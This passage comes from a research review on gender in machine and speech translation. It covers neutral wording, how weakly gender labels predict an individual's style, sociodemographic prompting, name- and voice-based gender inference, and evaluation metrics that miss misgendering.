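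An analysis of Qwen, which measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output, suggests why the label helped so little. The model relied mostly on the task description when producing the label, but more on the written guidelines and example translations when translating. The label contributed about equally whether or not the translation was neutral. Detailed guidelines and a system prompt improved the results, particularly for the larger models. A company that wants neutral translations should therefore provide good examples, and shouldn't assume that a model that recognises the problem will also solve it.

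All five models date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. Most of the people in these sentences are pensioners, commissioners and the like, so the results are weak evidence about sentences like "I am angry", where a short neutral wording is often available.

Results for French are similar. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested four language models on sentences that called for masculine, feminine or inclusive forms. Every model scored best on the masculine forms and worst on the inclusive ones, by both BLEU and COMET. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the sentences come from templates and Savoldi and colleagues caution that COMET can favour masculine forms. But when the prompt mentioned neutral forms, the models tended to make every sentence neutral, and the researchers had to add an instruction to use the ordinary masculine or feminine otherwise. A badly written instruction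 about inclusion could therefore produce a neutral form for a user who wants "enojada".

People who use newer endings may object to neutral wording even when it is fluent. Saunders and colleagues cite an argument from work on Portuguese that passive and reflexive constructions can themselves invalidate someone's identity. "Siento enojo" doesn't misgender a non-binary speaker, but it removes the "-e" that the speaker might want to be recognised by. Savoldi and colleagues accept that new forms serve a different purpose, making non-binary people more visible, and present neutral wording as a complement to those forms.

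This objection applies when the system knows, or could find out, which form the speaker wants. A speaker who has asked for "enojade" or "enojada" should get it. Neutral wording is most useful for an email from a stranger, where the system can't ask the writer and the reader could only guess.

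## How much a gender label predicts about one person's language

A speaker can ask in advance for the feminine "enojada", but few people could specify how they would phrase things in a language they don't speak, so a system that carries their style into a translation has to estimate it. Supporters of using gender expect a male or female label to improve the estimate. Critics reply that people of the same gender write too differently for the label to help much. Researchers can test part of this dispute by measuring how well gender and language predict each other.

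### Gender as a feature in text classification

The early evidence for using gender came from text classification, such as labelling a review as positive, neutral or negative (sentiment analysis) or identifying its topic. If women and men use some words differently, a program given the writer's gender should make fewer mistakes. In one comparison, "weakness" had a positive sense more often in women's writing than in men's. Volkova and colleagues reported gains from gender information in 2013, and Hovy's *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (2015) tested the idea on Trustpilot reviews from five countries.

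Hovy built word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words it tends to appear with. One set came from women's reviews, another from men's and a third, of the same size, from a mixture. Hovy then compared a pair of classifiers, one for each gender, with a single classifier trained on the mixture. Women gave more positive ratings than men, and their most common topic was pets, while men's was computers. Hovy therefore balanced the ratings and topics so that a classifier couldn't gain just from these differences.

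Knowing the reviewer's gender raised the average F1 score only slightly, from 61.92 to 62.16 out of 100 for sentiment and from 55.95 to 56.43 for topics. That is roughly one more correct answer in every 400 for sentiment and one in 200 for topics. Across the two tasks and five countries, the score rose in seven cases and fell in three, and only three of the rises were statistically significant. Where a reviewer hadn't stated a gender, Hovy guessed it from the first name if at least 95% of the people with that name had the same gender.

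Those classifiers had learned only from reviews. By the early 2020s, most systems started from transformer models, networks already trained on huge amounts of general text. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher, Hovy and colleagues (2023) tested whether gender still helped these systems. They trained a multilingual version of BERT further on Trustpilot reviews, both to fill in hidden words and to predict each reviewer's gender. A comparison model learned to fill in hidden words in the same reviews without gender labels. The researchers then repeated the experiment with versions of BERT built for a single language.

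The table gives average F1 scores on test sets with equal numbers of women and men. The two gender methods differ in whether the model predicted gender from the whole review or from the hidden words.

| Extra training | Sentiment, multilingual model | Topic, multilingual model | Sentiment, single-language models | Topic, single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 62.8 |
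| Reviews without gender | 68.0 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 63.0 |
| Reviews with gender, whole review | 68.1 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Reviews with gender, hidden words | 68.6 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 63.2 |

Compared with no extra training, the better gender method added 1.6 points for sentiment in the multilingual model, but 1.0 of those points came from training on more reviews. For topics, the model trained without gender labels did slightly better than both models trained with them. The multilingual model also shared its capacity among 104 languages, so any further training in Danish or French was likely to help it. In the single-language models, which had less need of further training, gender labels added 0.5 or 0.6 points for sentiment and at most 0.2 for topics, compared with the same training without them. Hung and colleagues found these differences statistically insignificant.

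In another control, the researchers trained English models on social media posts labelled by gender, then tested them on reviews. Scores fell, as expected, but they tended to fall further for the model trained with gender labels than for the one trained without them. If the labels had helped the model learn general differences between how women and men write, its scores should have fallen less.

The paper concludes that demographic information had a negligible effect, but a regression on all its results suggested that training with gender generally brought some gain, whereas training with age did not. Both findings are compatible with a real effect of about half a point on sentiment, which a company choosing a review classifier could reasonably ignore.

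### From a thousand tokens to one sentence

Translation systems usually choose words one sentence at a time, but the best results for predicting gender come from much longer texts. Rabinovich and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the speaker's gender in 77.3% of chunks of original English parliamentary speech, each about 1,000 tokens long.

Suppose the classifier gives each chunk a score, with higher scores for language more typical of women. Suppose also that women's and men's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. An accuracy of 77.3% then means the cutoff is about 0.75 standard deviations (the z-score) from each average.

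Next, assume that every token contributes independent evidence. In a text of *n* tokens, the gap between the averages grows in proportion to *n*, but the random spread grows only with the square root of *n*. Dividing one by the other, the z-score grows with the square root of the length. For a sentence of 20 tokens:

z = 0.75 × √(20 / 1,000) = 0.75 × 0.141 ≈ 0.106

A z-score of 0.106 corresponds to an accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 55% if it starts from 81.4%, the classifier's accuracy on original French speeches. By the same rule, reaching 90% would require about 2,900 tokens, or well over a hundred sentences of parliamentary speech.

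This figure is the accuracy of predicting gender from language, but a translation system would need to predict language from gender. The two accuracies are equal in a simple case where a sentence's whole gender signal lies in one choice between two equally common words. If a classifier can correctly guess the speaker's gender from that word 54% of the time, then women choose one of the words 54% of the time and men choose it 46% of the time. A system that knows the speaker's gender and picks the word that gender uses more often will match the speaker's choice 54% of the time, compared with 50% if it picks at random. On the same assumptions, gender accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the classifier's scores for single sentences.

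The independence assumption is probably wrong, which would make 54% too low. A speaker who says "I think" once is likely to say it again, and the repetitions add less evidence than the rule assumes. Each sentence must therefore be more predictive on its own for the classifier to reach 77.3% on a whole chunk. If every sentence in a chunk repeated the same evidence, one sentence would be as good as the whole chunk. The classifier also ignored content words, which can reveal more. Hung and colleagues' results provide a check, because their models also had to predict a reviewer's gender from all the words in a single review. The average F1 scores were between 60 and 64 on data with equal numbers of women and men. So a short text may predict gender better than the calculation suggests, but the prediction is still wrong more than a third of the time.

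Rabinovich and colleagues do not say that each chunk contained a single speaker. If a chunk combined sentences by several women, their personal habits would partly cancel out and leave what women in the parliament had in common. Such a chunk would be easier to classify than 1,000 tokens from one woman. Individual habits can differ a lot from the average, as they did in the groups of Twitter users that Bamman and colleagues found.

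When a text is long enough for a group's average style to matter, a translation system can observe the speaker's own style directly. This answers a possible argument for gendered style, that weak evidence adds up. Across a speech of 3,000 tokens, a gender label might predict quite well whether the speaker's function words lean towards the pattern for women or for men, but a system with the whole speech also has 3,000 tokens of the speaker's own words.

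### Telling a language model about the person

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a language model a person's gender, age, race or similar attributes so that it adapts its answer. It needs no new training data, because the model uses associations it has already learned about the group. Weak but accurate associations would do little harm, but they may also be false. This is hard to check with translation, because nobody knows how a particular Englishwoman would have phrased her sentence in French. It is easier to check with ratings, because researchers can compare the model's ratings with those of real people.

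Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 7,210 English texts. The models judged how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was or how polite a workplace email was. The 971 people who had rated these texts on five-point scales had also stated their gender, age, race and education. Each model judged the texts once with no information about the rater and again with profiles containing one or two of these attributes. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five answers and compared these probabilities with the ratings from the matching group.

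Their distance measure accounts for the whole spread of ratings. In one example, four men and four women rated the same Reddit comment from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. Both groups have the same average rating, but the women disagreed much more with one another. Turning the men's ratings into the women's requires moving both Bs down one step and one C up two steps. That is four steps for four raters, so the distance is 1. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

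Without a profile, the models matched women's and men's ratings about equally well, with an average gap in similarity of less than 0.01. The gap by race was larger. Models matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. Part of this gap arises because fewer Black people rated each text, which makes their ratings harder to match. When the researchers kept only one rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, but every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better.

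A gender profile therefore had almost nothing to correct, but it still changed the ratings. The table compares how much each group's ratings differed from the average of all raters with how much the group's profile changed instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference, offensiveness | Change with profile, offensiveness | Real difference, politeness | Change with profile, politeness |
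|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |

If the profiles worked as intended, they would change the models' ratings by as much as the real groups differ. Women in the data found the comments almost exactly as offensive as everyone else did, but models given a woman's profile rated them as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute this to a stereotype. For Black raters, the models' offensiveness ratings changed in the right direction but exaggerated the difference by about half.

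Across the three tasks, profiles moved the instruction-tuned models closer to the ratings of White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. The largest average loss in similarity was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the profiles reduced similarity by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.035 for both Asian raters and women. A profile that combined "woman" and "Black" reduced similarity by 0.087.

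Base models moved closer to every group when they received its profile, but a profile can improve the match without conveying anything about the group it names. On politeness, the models' initial ratings were too low for almost everyone, and most profiles raised them. Only five of the 11 profiles examined moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average.

The study doesn't cover non-binary people, because the researchers removed groups with too few raters for a stable comparison, which left only men and women. Its models are also smaller than the leading commercial ones, although size made practically no difference to how well the profiles worked within the range tested. A different wording, in which the model described itself in an interview, gave worse results for instruction-tuned models.

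These figures come from rating comments rather than phrasing sentences, so they can't be applied directly to translation. But they do show a risk that the 54% calculation leaves out. The calculation assumes that a system uses the true difference between women's and men's language, whereas a language model told that "the speaker is a woman" has only its own estimate of that difference, which may be too large or in the wrong direction.

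### Different cues for the same gender

Two papers from January 2026 found that it matters a great deal whether a model gets a person's gender from a statement, a name or earlier messages. The source should matter little if a gender label gives the model stable information about the person.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and legal rights. They chose questions whose correct answers did not depend on the user's gender or race. To signal gender, they added a first name, an explicit description or a real man or woman's earlier conversation with a language model. They compared the answers for men and women separately for each type of cue.

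In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, one suggesting an advantage for men and another an advantage for women. Testing only one cue would have given a different direction from most cues in 22.6% of cases. All the people in the data were Black or White Americans, and the researchers used only two gender categories.

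Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues to a user's identity in seven models and included non-binary people. They examined 24 combinations of a task with gender, race or age, and counted how many showed significantly different answers between groups. Answers differed in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, in nine when the cue was conversations written by real people, and in one when it was a name in the system prompt, where a company puts its standing instructions. Another cue produced the same differences in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations had produced them.

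The answers under different cues were still highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), because an answer about a symptom or a salary depends mainly on the question. They differed in the small part that depended on the person, which is the part personalisation is supposed to get right. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of an attribute as a request for a personalised answer, even when the attribute is irrelevant. If so, "I am a woman" at the top of a translation request could change the wording more than the signature "Anna" at the bottom. The change would depend on how the user conveyed her gender, not on how well her gender predicts her style.

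The models also treated non-binary people differently from men, women or both in six of the eight tasks, mostly when the prompt stated the person's gender. A model could be more than five percentage points less accurate for a non-binary user than for a man when judging who was at fault in a dispute or whether a medical claim was true.

In *It's How You Ask* (August 2026), Van Koevering and Field separated a person's way of writing from the gender of their name. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that earlier research had found more often in women's English, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", the pronoun "we" and adjectives such as "lovely". In this version, "compose an email" might become "Let's compose an email together". The other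 version was more direct and used "I".

In tests of four models, the version with hedges and "we" tended to get replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The names had no significant effect on any measure, while the effect of the writing style remained. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of a small Llama model could identify the version of the request with 98.8% accuracy, but the gender of the name with only 71.7%.

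These features can appear in anyone's writing, so a man who hedges would get a simpler reply than a woman who writes directly. That supports the critics' view that the text is a better guide than the label, but it doesn't show that models carry over a person's style faithfully. The versions associated with women were far more polite, yet the replies to them were no more polite, and they were simpler although nobody had asked for that. The experiment also made the features much more common than they are in practice. In the collection that the requests came from, about 5% of real prompts had hedges and fewer than 1% had tag questions.

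### Evidence from the person's own language

A system with examples of someone's language can estimate their habits directly. The number of examples needed to outweigh a gender label depends on how much people of the same gender differ in their language.

Suppose that, where either word would fit, women choose "really" over "exactly" 55% of the time on average and men 45%. Suppose too that individuals typically differ from their group's average by 15 percentage points. For a woman the system knows nothing else about, the best estimate is 55%, so it should choose "really". Now suppose it has seen ten of her own choices, and she used "exactly" in eight of them. In a standard statistical model of such choices, the group average carries the same weight as ten observations:

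(10 × 0.55 + 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.375

The system should now expect her to use "really" 37.5% of the time. For a man with the same record, the estimate would be 32.5%. The label still shifts the estimate by five percentage points, half as much as before, but it no longer changes which word the system should choose. After 90 observations, it would shift the estimate by only one point.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main disagreement, which is over how much individuals differ from their group's average. If they typically differed by only five points, the group average would be worth about 98 observations, and the label would stay useful for much longer. The case for gendered style is strongest when a system has a single short sentence and knows nothing else about its writer, but the evidence suggests that the label's advantage is small even then.

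*When Does Demographic Information Help?* describes a hate-speech classifier that gives the text a similar priority.

In this 2026 paper, the researchers train the classifier on the text alone, then freeze it. They then train a small component to correct its answers using the rater's demographics, giving extra weight to examples where the text leaves the classifier uncertain. A translation system could similarly use the gender label only when the source sentence doesn't favour one wording over another.

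Studies of real people also support using evidence about the individual. Orlikowski and colleagues, who compiled the ratings that Occhipinti and colleagues used, found in 2025 that a rater's own past ratings predict their judgements better than demographic labels do. Michel and Neubig adapted translation systems to individual speakers, and these systems kept more of what distinguishes each speaker than an ordinary system did. However, the comparison does not show how much of that improvement a gender label could have achieved.

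More recent models can pick up some of an individual's style from very little text. Scalena and colleagues tested this on literary translation, using a classifier to estimate the probability that a passage was by the intended translator, another human translator of the same novel, or a machine. Putting 20 passages by the intended translator in the prompt raised the average probability for that translator from about 0.1 to between 0.24 and 0.32, while COMET scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

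The researchers also had GPT-4o write a description of the translator's style from the 20 passages. Models that received only the description reached between 0.20 and 0.30, and each did better with the examples. Even with examples, the imitation was far from complete, since most of the probability still went to the machine or the other translator. A gender label is a much vaguer description than GPT-4o's, though the study did not test one.

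The experiment imitated a translator, not a speaker. The 20 passages were in English, the language the models were writing in, so the models could copy the translator's vocabulary and sentence patterns directly. An English speaker who needs a French translation usually has no French writing for the system to copy. Twenty of her English emails would show her habits, but the system would still have to work out which French wording corresponds to them.

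## How systems obtain the gender: statements, names, voices and stereotypes

A woman's English emails may show how she likes to phrase things, but they rarely settle whether an Italian translation should call her "stanco" or "stanca" (tired). A system can get her gender from several sources. Suppose that Andrea, a German mechanic, says in an English voice message that she was tired after rebuilding an engine, and an app translates it into Italian. If she has chosen feminine forms in the app's settings, it should write "ero stanca". Her name suggests the masculine, because Andrea is usually a male name in Italy. Her voice probably suggests the feminine. A system that has picked up stereotypes about mechanics would treat the mention of an engine as a sign that the speaker is a man.

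The setting records Andrea's declared gender, the gender she stated herself. A value inferred from her name, voice or subject is ascribed gender, because it comes from someone or something else. Both can be wrong, but Andrea can correct a setting. She may never learn that the app inferred her gender from her name, especially if she doesn't read Italian.

| Source | Who or what decides the value | How it usually fails | Who gets most of the errors |
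|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The speaker | The system ignores it or applies it to someone else | Speakers whose forms the system handles badly |
| Name | The speaker's parents and whoever compiled the name data | The name is unisex, rare or gendered differently elsewhere | Many East Asian people, and trans and non-binary people |
| Voice | A model's learned link between sound and gender | The voice doesn't match the speaker's forms | Some trans people, children and people with vocal impairments |
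| Topic | Stereotypes in the training data | The speaker's work or interests go against the stereotype | People like Andrea |
| Nothing | The masculine default | The speaker doesn't use masculine forms | Women |

Some gender labels fall between declared and ascribed. Most of the speech research described below uses labels that Gaido and colleagues took from the pronouns in speakers' TED profiles. Later papers call these labels self-declared, which is roughly right, although someone other than the speaker may have written the profile.

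### What a name can show

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, reviewed what researchers can learn about people from their names. They distinguish a person's identity from how others perceive that person. A name can be good evidence of perception, since many readers will assume that "Anna" is a woman. It is weaker evidence of identity, because Anna's parents chose it before she could say anything about herself. They repeat advice from a 1981 study of names that inferences "must be to the givers of these names, not to their bearers".

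The gender a name suggests also varies by place and period, and people change their names. In one survey cited by Gautam and colleagues, half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name chose a gender-neutral one. Looking up a gender-neutral name gives no clear gender, and if an account still holds the user's old name, the lookup may give the wrong one.

The only way to measure how often a tool gets identity wrong is to ask the people concerned, and an error rate from one population is weak evidence about another. Gautam and colleagues discuss a test on nearly 20,000 people who had written English-language social science articles and reported their own gender and race. Error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and reached 100% for some groups. They point out that these figures wouldn't apply to a system whose users are mainly in India.

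Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, ran a more international test. They submitted the names of 11,999 marathon runners from 137 countries to three commercial tools and compared the answers with the gender the runners had reported. The table gives the results for names submitted without nationality. The last two columns also count names that a tool failed to label.

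| Tool | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | All errors, European runners | All errors, Asian runners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

The tools do well for Europeans, which fits the high accuracy that Rabinovich and colleagues reported when they used Genderize on members of the European Parliament. Chinese names are much harder, and even NamSor, the best of the three, made errors for 23% of Chinese runners. Many Chinese given names suit any gender, and names written with different characters can share one spelling in the Latin alphabet. Knowing that Andrea is German would help, but adding nationality made little difference overall. It cut Gender API's total errors from 8.7% to 7.5% and left NamSor's almost unchanged.

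A developer can reduce wrong labels by accepting only confident ones. At a threshold of 90%, NamSor's errors among the names it labelled fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners no longer had a label. Many of those runners were probably Asian, since the tool did worst on Asian names. A researcher can leave unlabelled people out of a study, although this skews it, but a translation app still has to translate their sentences. If the app treats a missing label as masculine, a Chinese woman with an unclear name still gets the wrong form.

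The marathon study sampled only runners in the women's and men's categories, so it can't show what happens to non-binary people. Gautam and colleagues note that a tool with only two gender labels mislabels nearly all non-binary people by design.

Names work better for describing groups than individuals. *Gender-based disparities and biases in science* (2023) used a French name database to estimate the share of women at a scientific conference. The database returned no gender for 12.5% of participants, but the estimate was 50.3%, close to the 50.8% from participants' own answers. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but not in translation, where a woman who receives the masculine "stanco" still has a wrong translation even if a man receives the feminine "stanca".

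Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer a real person's identity from a name. One could defend the practice with the marathon figures. NamSor mislabelled 5% of the women, whereas a system with no information can use masculine forms for nine women in ten. On those numbers, inferring gender from a signature such as "Anna" would give far fewer women the wrong form. This defence is strongest when nobody can ask the person. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (2018) prefers self-identification, but calls automated methods unavoidable in large studies of historical data, where asking isn't feasible. That reason doesn't apply to an app that can ask its user.

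### How speech systems use the voice

A cascade system discards Andrea's voice when it transcribes her message. A direct system could use her voice, and Bentivogli and colleagues built MuST-SHE partly to find out whether audio reduces gender errors. Fucci and colleagues showed in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* that the answer depends on the system's design.

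In a speech translation system, an encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), from which the rest of the system produces the translation. Fucci and colleagues left each system unchanged and trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, on these vectors. The probe learns how much weight to give each vector, combines them accordingly and predicts "she" or "he" for the whole recording. If it succeeds with speakers who weren't in its training data, the vectors contain information about gender, but the translation system doesn't necessarily use it.

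The researchers compared three systems. One has the older design, a single encoder-decoder network trained on TED talks and their translations. The other two, Meta's SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, attach a speech encoder to a text translation model. An adapter between them compresses the encoder's vectors and converts them into a form the text model can process.

The table gives averages for Spanish, French and Italian on sentences from MuST-SHE in which only the voice indicates the speaker's gender. The probe's score is an F1 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50.

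| System | Probe, before adapter | Probe, final vectors | Accuracy, women's forms | Accuracy, men's forms | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| Older design | no adapter | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |

In ZeroSwot, the encoder's vectors contain clear information about the speaker's gender, but the adapter removes most of it, probably because it makes speech resemble the text model's usual input, which carries no information about voice. The older system has the lowest COMET score but gets by far the most feminine forms right.

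Across the three systems and three languages, the probe's score and gender accuracy rose together almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine points come from only three systems, which also differ in their training. Information about the voice also isn't enough to ensure correct translations. In the older system, the probe recognised about 99% of the women, but the system still got more than a fifth of the gendered forms for them wrong.

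### The dilemma about using the voice

Fucci and colleagues found that removing information about gender makes a system less fair to women, although researchers often assume it makes systems fairer. Without this information, the system defaults to masculine forms. But a system that keeps it can misgender people whose voice doesn't match the gendered forms they use for themselves, so Fucci and colleagues don't simply recommend using the voice.

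Bansal and colleagues started with a system that had learned from translations produced by text software without access to the audio, so it inherited the masculine default. They adapted one version to choose gendered forms from the speaker's voice, and also trained its encoder to predict the speaker's gender label from the audio. Accuracy on women's forms rose from 10% to 87% in Spanish and from 9% to 85% in Italian, while accuracy on men's forms fell by less than two points. Most women would benefit greatly, but the test included hardly anyone whose voice conflicts with the forms they use, so it couldn't show how much the change harmed such speakers.

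Letting speakers override the gender inferred from their voice reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. In Bansal and colleagues' three-mode system, the automatic mode was four to six points less accurate than the version that only followed the voice, for both women and men. They think the more complicated training made it harder to learn from the audio. Gaido and colleagues showed with reversed labels that a system can keep following the voice when a tag contradicts it, so an override also has to be strong enough to prevail. And it only helps people who know about it. If a trans woman has never opened the settings, the system infers her gender from her voice, which also raises legal questions about biometric categorisation.

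### How voice, habit and the word "I" combine

The probe shows what information a system holds. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti and colleagues tested what makes a system choose one gendered form over the other. They studied two older systems trained only on TED talks, so they could count how often each form appeared in the training data.

In that data, about 70% of the occurrences of the words examined were masculine. But the systems didn't simply copy the more common form of each word. In Italian, the more accurate system produced 152 feminine words, including 140 that appear more often in the masculine. It had learned a general preference for masculine forms, but something in the audio could override it.

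To measure that preference, the researchers replaced everything the decoder received from the audio with zeros. The decoder could then use only the words already written and what it had learned about the target language. On average, it gave masculine forms 74% to 81% of the probability, depending on the language, which is more than their share of the training data. In one example, where a woman says that she has "become" something, the decoder gave the masculine "diventato" 85% of the probability without the audio and the feminine "diventata" 99% with it.

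The researchers then masked small regions of the recording's spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch and moment. They ranked the regions by how much the masking changed the probabilities of the two forms. Masking the top 1% to 20% reversed the gender of the translated word in 37% to 47% of cases.

The most influential frequencies were those of the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers. They mattered more than pitch, which earlier researchers had expected to matter most. Software that changes only the pitch of a recording would therefore probably not hide a speaker's gender from these systems.

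More surprisingly, in the more accurate system, the word "I" was the most influential part of the recording in 36% to 46% of the reversed cases. A written "I" is the same for everyone, but a spoken "I" carries the speaker's voice and also shows whom the sentence is about. The system uses it much as a text system uses "she" or "he". The less accurate system relied on such words far less often and got only 39% to 50% of women's forms right.

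Masking reversed feminine words much more easily than masculine ones, the same asymmetry that Manna and colleagues found in text models. In Italian, it reversed 52% of the feminine words and 21% of the masculine ones. Poor audio might therefore harm women more than men, though Conti and colleagues didn't test noisy recordings.

Masking failed to reverse more than half of the words, so this mechanism explains only some of the choices. The researchers also didn't test language models that accept speech, which may work differently. Like Fucci and colleagues, they don't advocate inferring gender from a voice.

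### When the topic outweighs the voice

In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested speech models on the kind of conflict that Andrea's message creates. They used a language model to write first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, with no words that reveal the speaker's gender. They had ten passages for each type of topic in each of English, Spanish and Mandarin. A synthetic male voice and a synthetic female voice read every passage, making 180 recordings.

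They then asked five models to state the speaker's gender in one word. The table gives the percentage of answers that contradicted the voice.

| Model | Topic matches voice | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
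| Step-Audio-2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

GPT-4o-audio did worst. Across the three languages, it misgendered the speaker in 90% of recordings where the topic's gender stereotype didn't match the voice, compared with 2% where it did. In English, it called men "female" every time they spoke about a stereotypically feminine topic. Kimi-Audio made no such errors in English or Spanish, so the problem isn't inevitable.

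Compared with matching topics, neutral topics give better evidence that the models had the information in the voice and overrode it. Liu and colleagues cite the low error rates for matching topics, but a model that ignored the voice would also do well on those recordings, because the topic alone gives the right answer. On neutral topics, Gemini 2.5 was wrong only 3% of the time, so it could clearly identify the speaker's gender from the voice. Yet when the topic clashed with the voice, it contradicted about half of the voices in Spanish and Mandarin. The case is weaker for GPT-4o-audio, which made errors on 29% of the neutral recordings.

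Speech models differ in how well they can recognise a speaker's gender. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models could identify the perceived gender of synthetic voices with six English accents. One was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while the others scored 78.3% and 98.3%.

The experiment measured how models described the speaker and which pronouns they used in summaries, where "she" also became more common with feminine topics. It didn't measure gender agreement in translation, so the 90% figure is not an error rate for speech translation. The experiment did include a translation task, but it was from Spanish and Mandarin into English, where "I was tired" is the same for every speaker, and the output contained almost no gendered pronouns. The researchers also picked the passages with the strongest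 stereotypes and used one voice per gender in each language. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. A direct test would have women and men say "I was tired" in passages about engines and nurseries, then count the masculine and feminine endings in the Italian translations.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert et al., 2025) tested 22 speech translation systems on WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT in which the correct form depends on a pronoun in the sentence, not on the speaker's voice. When the speech recogniser Whisper was combined with the language model Gemma 3, F1 was 26% lower for women than for men, but with Whisper and Tower+ it was 4% higher. Both systems used the same recogniser, so the difference came from the translation model. This agrees with the text experiments by Manna and colleagues, in which Tower+ was the best at using pronouns.

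Six of the 22 systems were language models that take speech directly, and their gaps ranged from 9% for Voxtral to 66% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Access to audio evidently doesn't remove the tendencies a language model acquired from text.

### Why standard scores miss these errors

The same 22 systems looked much fairer when Papi and colleagues compared general translation quality for male and female speakers, with scores differing by less than 3% for all but one system. But the scoring model received only text, so it could not determine whether Andrea should be "stanco" or "stanca". BLEU has a similar weakness. When Bansal and colleagues raised accuracy on women's forms by 77 points in Spanish, BLEU on those sentences rose by only 3.9.

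In May 2026, Züfle and colleagues tried giving the score access to the audio. Of the two existing audio-based scores, BLASER rated the matching MuST-SHE translation higher about 52% of the time and SpeechQE only 31% to 37%, with ties counted as errors.

The researchers then trained their own score, SpeechCOMET, on human ratings of speech translations. The versions that used only audio for the source rated the matching translation higher in 51% to 53% of pairs. The researchers also used Qwen2.5 Omni, a language model that accepts audio, as a judge. It often gave both translations the same score, and otherwise showed no sign of detecting the mismatch. Prompting it to attend to cues in the voice did not consistently improve its results.

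Probes helped to explain the failure. One version of SpeechCOMET used SONAR, an encoder trained to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, and those vectors contained little information about gender. The version built on Whisper did retain this information, as did Qwen2.5 Omni, but neither used it for scoring.

SpeechCOMET hardly used the audio. When the researchers replaced each recording with a random one, the SONAR version's correlation with human ratings fell only from 20.1 to 17.0, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. The correlation for the text-based COMETKiwi fell from 34.6 to 9.7 when it received the wrong source text. SpeechCOMET had apparently learned to score translations mainly on whether they read as good sentences. Züfle and colleagues think the human ratings contain too few cases where the voice makes a difference, and they call for training data designed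 around such cases.

Such data could produce a score that detects when a woman receives masculine forms, but the score could also repeat the mistake of inferring gender from voice. Züfle and colleagues want a score that uses speech to prefer the translation that matches the speaker's gender. If audio is the score's only source of information about the speaker, it has to infer gender from the voice. This works on MuST-SHE, where voices and labels almost always agree. For a trans woman with a deep voice, the same score would mark "stanca" as an error and "stanco" as correct.

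Scoring systems by whether their gendered forms match speakers' voices could distort comparisons between them. Suppose that ten of 1,000 speakers have voices that don't match the forms they prefer. System A always follows the voice, so it is right for the other 990. System B follows each speaker's stated preference but makes random errors 3% of the time, so it is right for about 970. A score that matched forms to voices without error would give System A 100% and System B about 96%. It would also count as errors the correct forms System B gave those ten people. Developers who relied on the score would choose System A, which always gives those ten the wrong forms.

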